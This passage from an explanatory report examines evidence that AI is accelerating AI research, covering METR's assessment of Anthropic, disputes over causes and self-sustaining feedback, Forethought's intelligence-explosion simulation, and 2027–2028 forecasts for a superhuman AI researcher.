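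The rise from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August is more informative than the 26 per cent itself. That figure is too high, but if the models' ratings were equally inflated in both months, the growth is real.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids many of these problems because it starts from the models that Anthropic produced. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list of the data, including scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

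METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Because the index is roughly logarithmic, if a company's effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, a rate 1.9 times as high would mean almost 80-fold growth a year.

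The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. METR repeated the calculation with different analytical choices and got results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Overall, it judged the acceleration to be "around twice", but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view.

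Including the internal scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's recent documents, to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in the pace before or after it. The internal scores make that reading hard to maintain, but part of the rise could still be a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data well. If that is right, the lasting acceleration is about a third smaller than METR's figure, because the pace rose by 63 per cent rather than 90.

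The estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on public models two weeks later. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this evidence included newly added tasks that take judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. An index of checkable tasks may therefore overstate how quickly AI is getting better at choosing research directions.

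*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears on whether shortages of compute and judgement could hold research back, but outsiders can't evaluate it because Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of its forecasts. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

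Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. This gives little reason to doubt the main estimate, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary research paper.

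The weaker measures give somewhat lower figures. If Cotra is right that algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of capability progress, they account for half to two-thirds of that progress. The eightfold rise in code implies that research is 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, which would then speed up capability progress by only 15 to 50 per cent. The fourfold gain reported in the survey would speed it up by about 55 to 75 per cent. The code and survey figures date from the first half of 2026, whereas METR's data run to October, so they don't necessarily conflict with a doubling.

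### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR puts AI's contribution at 80 per cent. If that is a share of the extra pace, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

METR reached this figure by judgement, after considering other explanations. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, when AI was less useful to researchers. Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life" in AI's ability to do the most important training work alone, which is consistent with AI speeding people up a good deal without replacing them.

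Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 per cent. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company also uses compute to run experiments. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to double its experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of software progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Labour therefore accounts for 55 per cent of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Applying that proportion to METR's 80 per cent leaves about 44 per cent for AI.

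Whether the rest should count as AI's effect depends on the purpose. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had made them more valuable, AI did in a sense cause the acceleration. But a forecast that assumes a fixed stock of chips has to leave that part out. Tadepalli also concludes that limits on research compute would slow AI development more than METR's figure suggests.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raised a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, responding to METR's assessment soon after it appeared. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about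 four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's pace has doubled once. Anthropic may have begun large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI.

A later start on reasoning would also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, because a change at one company has less effect on an industry-wide trend. Epoch AI found that scores rose faster after reasoning models appeared, which suggests that a change in training methods can produce a break of about the size METR measured. But METR based its estimate of AI's contribution on interviews and internal data as well as the graph, and a later start on reasoning doesn't explain why Anthropic's researchers report getting so much more done with AI.

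Anthropic's scores over the next year should help show whether a change in training or AI assistance caused the acceleration. If it was a change in training, the scores should keep rising at about the present rate. If it was AI assistance, they should rise even faster as the models improve, unless something else becomes a bottleneck.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Under Cunningham and colleagues' test, acceleration sustains itself only if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

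Figures from earlier sections roughly reproduce this threshold. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If β is about 1, the doubling also makes ideas twice as hard to find. Those 4.5 points therefore have to double research productivity just to keep progress steady:

ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.15 per point

For the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used the engineers' reports of being about four times as productive. The index had risen by about 16 points since coding agents appeared, so the gain was:

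ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09 per point

To pass the test over those 16 points, the engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

Both numbers could be wrong by enough to change the result. If β were 0.56 instead of 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise more slowly, and a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But the survey measured people's productivity, while the test concerns research as a whole, which also needs experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour raises research output 2.1-fold, or only about 5 per cent per point.

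Progress can become twice as fast without passing the test, because a company's training compute is growing too. At 9 per cent per point, a doubling of efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive but ideas twice as hard to find, so with everything else fixed, the next doubling takes about 35 per cent longer.

Suppose the company also doubles its training compute. This improves the model by another 4.5 points and multiplies research productivity by another 1.5, without using up any ideas. Research is now 2.2 times as productive and ideas are twice as hard to find, so progress is about 9 per cent faster. After eight such rounds, progress is twice as fast. But if training compute stops growing, progress starts to slow.

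METR found that training compute did not grow faster than before. This is consistent with an acceleration that depends on compute, because steady growth in compute is enough once AI is good enough at research that each new model noticeably speeds up the work.

The survey is from April, so a later one might give a different answer. At 14 points a year, the best score on the index rises by about eight points in seven months. To pass the test for April to November, research would have had to become about 3.4 times as productive again.

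Code volume is the only measure that suggests a gain of that kind. It rose from 8 to 45 times its old level. If that rise made researchers 2.4 times as productive in a quarter, and the index rises by about 3.5 points a quarter, the gain is 25 per cent per point. Allowing for experiments reduces it to about 14 per cent, almost exactly the threshold. But this assumes the additional code was as useful as the earlier code, which is doubtful.

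METR's figure of 1.9 combines the effects of AI, compute and everything else, so we can't use it to answer the question either. A proper test would measure how much each new model raised the rate of algorithmic progress with compute held fixed. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can't do the calculation.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in a September publication that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. That is still the most likely conclusion, but it is less certain than it was then. They already had evidence that the gain per point was increasing, and METR has since found faster progress with no obvious bottleneck ahead.

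### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI and Google have published figures that mostly show how much they use AI. OpenAI's internal coding models took a rapidly growing share of its research compute in the first half of 2026, and Alphabet reported that AI generates half of Google's new code. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. A company could use a hundred times as much compute for coding agents because they are a hundred times as useful, or because it now also uses them for trivial jobs.

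Anthropic has disclosed more, and its estimates have risen over the year. In April it estimated that AI was still well short of doubling the speed of research. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In late September, according to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

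The August statement was more confident than the evidence behind it. According to Brinsa, METR read a private version of the report that gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

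The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had crossed it.

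On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The policy covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones, and Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It did not accept that its current models had already produced the required acceleration.

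## Combine the estimates into a forecast

The worked example so far sets no limit on efficiency, so efficiency keeps doubling for as long as the calculation runs. Real software must eventually stop improving, so a forecast needs an estimate of how much further efficiency can rise, as well as a starting pace and a rule for how the pace changes.

### How much room is left

Physics ultimately limits how efficient chips can become. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses roughly 7 × 10^-13 joules per arithmetic operation, over 200 million times as much. One operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, chips could become more than 200,000 times as efficient before reaching Landauer's limit.

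Getting near that limit would take new kinds of chip, so it matters little for a software explosion on existing chips. That explosion is limited by how much software can get out of each operation. No program will make a pocket calculator think like an expert. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights can't store more than two gigabytes of knowledge, however well its developers train it, and it can learn only facts contained in its data or its own experiments.

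Nobody knows how far software is from this ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, estimates the distance by comparing AI training with human learning. A brain performs an estimated 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take 10^28 calculations, which makes human learning about 10,000 times as efficient. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to a million times.

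Human learning isn't the limit either, so they list ways to improve on it and guess at the size of each.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
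| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row depends on a rule of thumb that language models should train on about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable number. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, so by this rule it should learn from 2 × 10^15 pieces of data. Davidson and Houlden count one piece per second for 30 years, or about 10^9, which is two million times fewer. But a second of sight and sound may hold far more than one piece of data, and they accept that the rule may not apply to brains.

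The low guesses multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 billion because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling between a million and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first fully automated system. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

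The estimate is mostly guesswork, and Forethought calls it a massive remaining uncertainty. Even the lowest ceiling is far above any gain on record, since the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell only 700-fold in seven years. The estimate still suggests that a ceiling is unlikely to stop an explosion in its first few months.

### From four inputs to a probability

Forethought simulates what happens after full automation if the stock of chips stays fixed. The simulation has four uncertain inputs.

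| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r), with compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room below the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Elasticity of progress with respect to AI labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up depends on how much labour full automation adds. Davidson and Houlden assume 30 AI researchers for each human one, all thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. They give labour and compute a weight of 0.5 each in research, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because researchers get in each other's way. Together these make software progress about 15 times as fast.

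Surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made many of the easy improvements.

The simulation runs as follows:

1. Take the recent doubling time of software, three months, and divide it by the initial speed-up.
2. Double the software and add the time this took to the total.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which shortens it if r is above 1.
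4. Reduce r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The three-month figure is shorter than the 4.5 months in the worked example because it includes improvements made after the main training run and extra credit for new capabilities.

At the median values, the first doubling takes 11 days and the next takes 97 per cent as long. About a sixth of the way to the ceiling, r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. The typical simulated explosion therefore starts with a large jump in speed and then accelerates very little.

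Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. They give about a 60 per cent chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten. They are counting years of overall progress and assume that software has contributed half of it, so achieving three years of progress in one through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

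The initial speed-up affects the forecast most directly, because doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast. Its distribution alone nearly reproduces the headline results. Each doubling between 2 and 32 is equally likely, so there is a 60 per cent chance of starting above 6 and a 17 per cent chance of starting above 20, which would bring ten years of progress in one year. Over a full year, the runs that accelerate roughly offset the runs that slow down.

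Returns and the ceiling matter more for the extreme outcomes. Ten years of progress in four months would require software to improve 60 times as fast as before, nearly twice the largest initial speed-up. The chance of this in the simulation is 12 per cent, and it happens only in runs where progress accelerates after the jump.

Forethought also tried two variants. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain each new system hardly changed the results. Letting AI's contribution grow gradually before full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18 to 32 per cent, mainly because that variant started with higher returns and more room below the ceiling.

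Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They concede that returns could collapse long before the ceiling, or hold up until just below it. Their formula also lets labour replace compute without limit. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a 900-fold increase in labour would achieve less than they assume. But they also leave out growth in the number of chips, which would add to progress.

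### Extrapolations from the latest data

Davidson and Houlden's probabilities apply only once AI research is fully automated. Since METR found in November 2026 that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, several forecasters have tried to estimate when full automation will happen.

Cotra estimated that doubling the pace of progress takes a four- to ninefold speed-up in researchers' labour. Sustaining that pace takes a larger speed-up, because the easy ideas run out sooner while the human staff grows no faster than before. Cotra therefore puts the present speed-up at perhaps tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every actual day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported about twelvefold. If better AI keeps speeding up the researchers who build it, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

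Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and the extrapolation holds only if the acceleration compounds. She also had not seen the unredacted evidence. The argument works better as a warning that such an outcome is possible than as a central forecast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI speeds up researchers anywhere near sevenfold. If research output rises with the square root of the number of staff, a sevenfold speed-up is worth as much as 49 times the staff. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI put a similar choice to its own researchers, they typically said they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

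The OpenAI question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so 1.3 understates the total effect of AI. But it is still far below ten. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, which would be surprising if the company with the best internal models were increasing its lead.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, has made the most detailed forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates when the "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

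| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July to December 2027 |
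| Run the full AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028.

The methods give fairly similar results, but they are not independent, because each relies on METR's assessment, Anthropic's reports about itself, or both. If AI's contribution is smaller than METR thinks, most of the dates are too early.

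The earliest date also comes from an unusual set of simulations. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The few simulations that match this speed-up may be the realistic ones, or the model may leave something out. The group looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion.

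The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found progress running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they raised to about 75 per cent in July. By April, Kokotajlo's central date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little in August. In November the group judged AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

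In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings made him expect full automation much sooner, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The first link now looks much stronger. The second has changed little, because a doubling of pace rules out only the most severe shortages of compute, and a shortage could still appear later. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also increased its experiment compute, the evidence for the second link is even weaker.

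Other forecasters still disagree widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030, but earlier in the year thought it was most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance at more than 50 per cent.

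### What experts expected in 2025

In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in general forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. When METR asked them to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' to 18 per cent.

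This forecast hasn't resolved yet, but its threshold of a threefold acceleration now looks closer. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. If 6 points a year is a fair guide to the pace before 2024, the threshold is 18 points a year, only about 30 per cent faster than the recent trend.

Some results have already come earlier than other forecasts from the same year suggested. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the top score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, although that meant solving only five of 15 problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues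 (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

These misses are a reason to shift other 2025 forecasts towards faster progress. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because programming and mathematics are among the easiest skills to train.

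Interviews help explain why experts disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data, which one company researcher said "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Fifteen distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected having good ideas to be harder for AI.

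Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the recent progress, but sceptical interviewees noted that companies also have a financial incentive to exaggerate. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts don't show what the whole field believes. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 expert workshop that also ended in disagreement about how likely rapid acceleration was.

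### The worked example with every limit added

The final version of the worked example keeps the first doubling of 4.5 months, a λ of 1 and a fixed stock of chips. Three inputs now vary:

- Returns to research effort are 0.96, the figure from OpenAI's spending and staff, 1.39, the starting value, or 3.21, the top of the range for language models.
- Labour's weight in research is a third, a half, or 1, which means that compute is never scarce.
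- The shortest possible round, which brings at most one doubling, is three months, one month or one week.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − w) times as long as the last, where w is labour's weight, unless the doubling time has reached its minimum. The table shows how long efficiency takes to rise a thousandfold. The last column also assumes that the pace jumps eightfold at full automation, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate.

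| Case | r | Labour's weight | Shortest round | Time without a jump | Time with an eightfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.96 | 1/3 | Three months | 80 years | 10.5 years |
| Middle | 1.39 | 1/2 | One month | 8 years | 13 months |
| High | 3.21 | 1 | One week | 12 months | 3 months |

The answers run from three months to 80 years, although every input comes from a published estimate or a plausible guess.

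In the middle case, the AI workforce can't keep up as ideas get harder to find, so the acceleration never sustains itself. With the jump, the laboratory still makes almost four years of software progress in 13 months. Evidence that r is below 1 is therefore little reassurance to someone worried about the speed of change.

The jump also changes the forecast most. Without it, the middle case takes 98 months instead of 13. With the jump, the time ranges from 10 to 52 months when only the returns vary, 10 to 26 when only labour's weight varies, and 12 to 30 when only the shortest round varies.

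A ceiling on efficiency matters mostly when progress is already slow. If efficiency can rise at most a millionfold, and returns shrink steadily on the way there, as in Forethought's model, the middle case with the jump takes 25 months instead of 13. The high case without the jump takes only about a week longer.

### How such forecasts go wrong

Forecasters often multiply speed-ups that share a bottleneck, which overstates their combined effect. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for programming and five waiting for chips. One tool makes programming five times as fast, which shortens the project to six weeks, a speed-up of 1.67. Another makes programming twice as fast, which by itself would give a speed-up of 1.33. Multiplying the two gives 2.2, but with both tools the project takes five and a half weeks, a speed-up of 1.8.

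Combining extreme values produces an unlikely scenario. If seven independent factors each have a one in ten chance of being near their maximum, the chance that all seven are near it at once is one in ten million. The low and high cases in the worked example are less likely than the middle one for the same reason. A forecaster who needs probabilities should draw the inputs at random many times, as Davidson and Houlden did.

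A short trend can also be consistent with several futures. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled once. If it doubles every year from now on, it will be about 32 times the old pace in four years, but if the change was a one-time increase, it will still be about twice the old pace. A year of data can't reliably distinguish these two cases, so a forecast should include both.

A forecast that converts benchmark scores directly into research labour will probably put full automation too early, because work inside a company is messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of task that AI completes inside AI companies, at an 80 per cent success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

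To get from a date for a superhuman AI researcher to a date for superintelligence, forecasters need to estimate how long the AI would take to collect data and practise in other fields. They may also leave this time out by treating AI that excels at AI research as if it were already superhuman at everything. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that its findings don't show how quickly such a system would master other fields.
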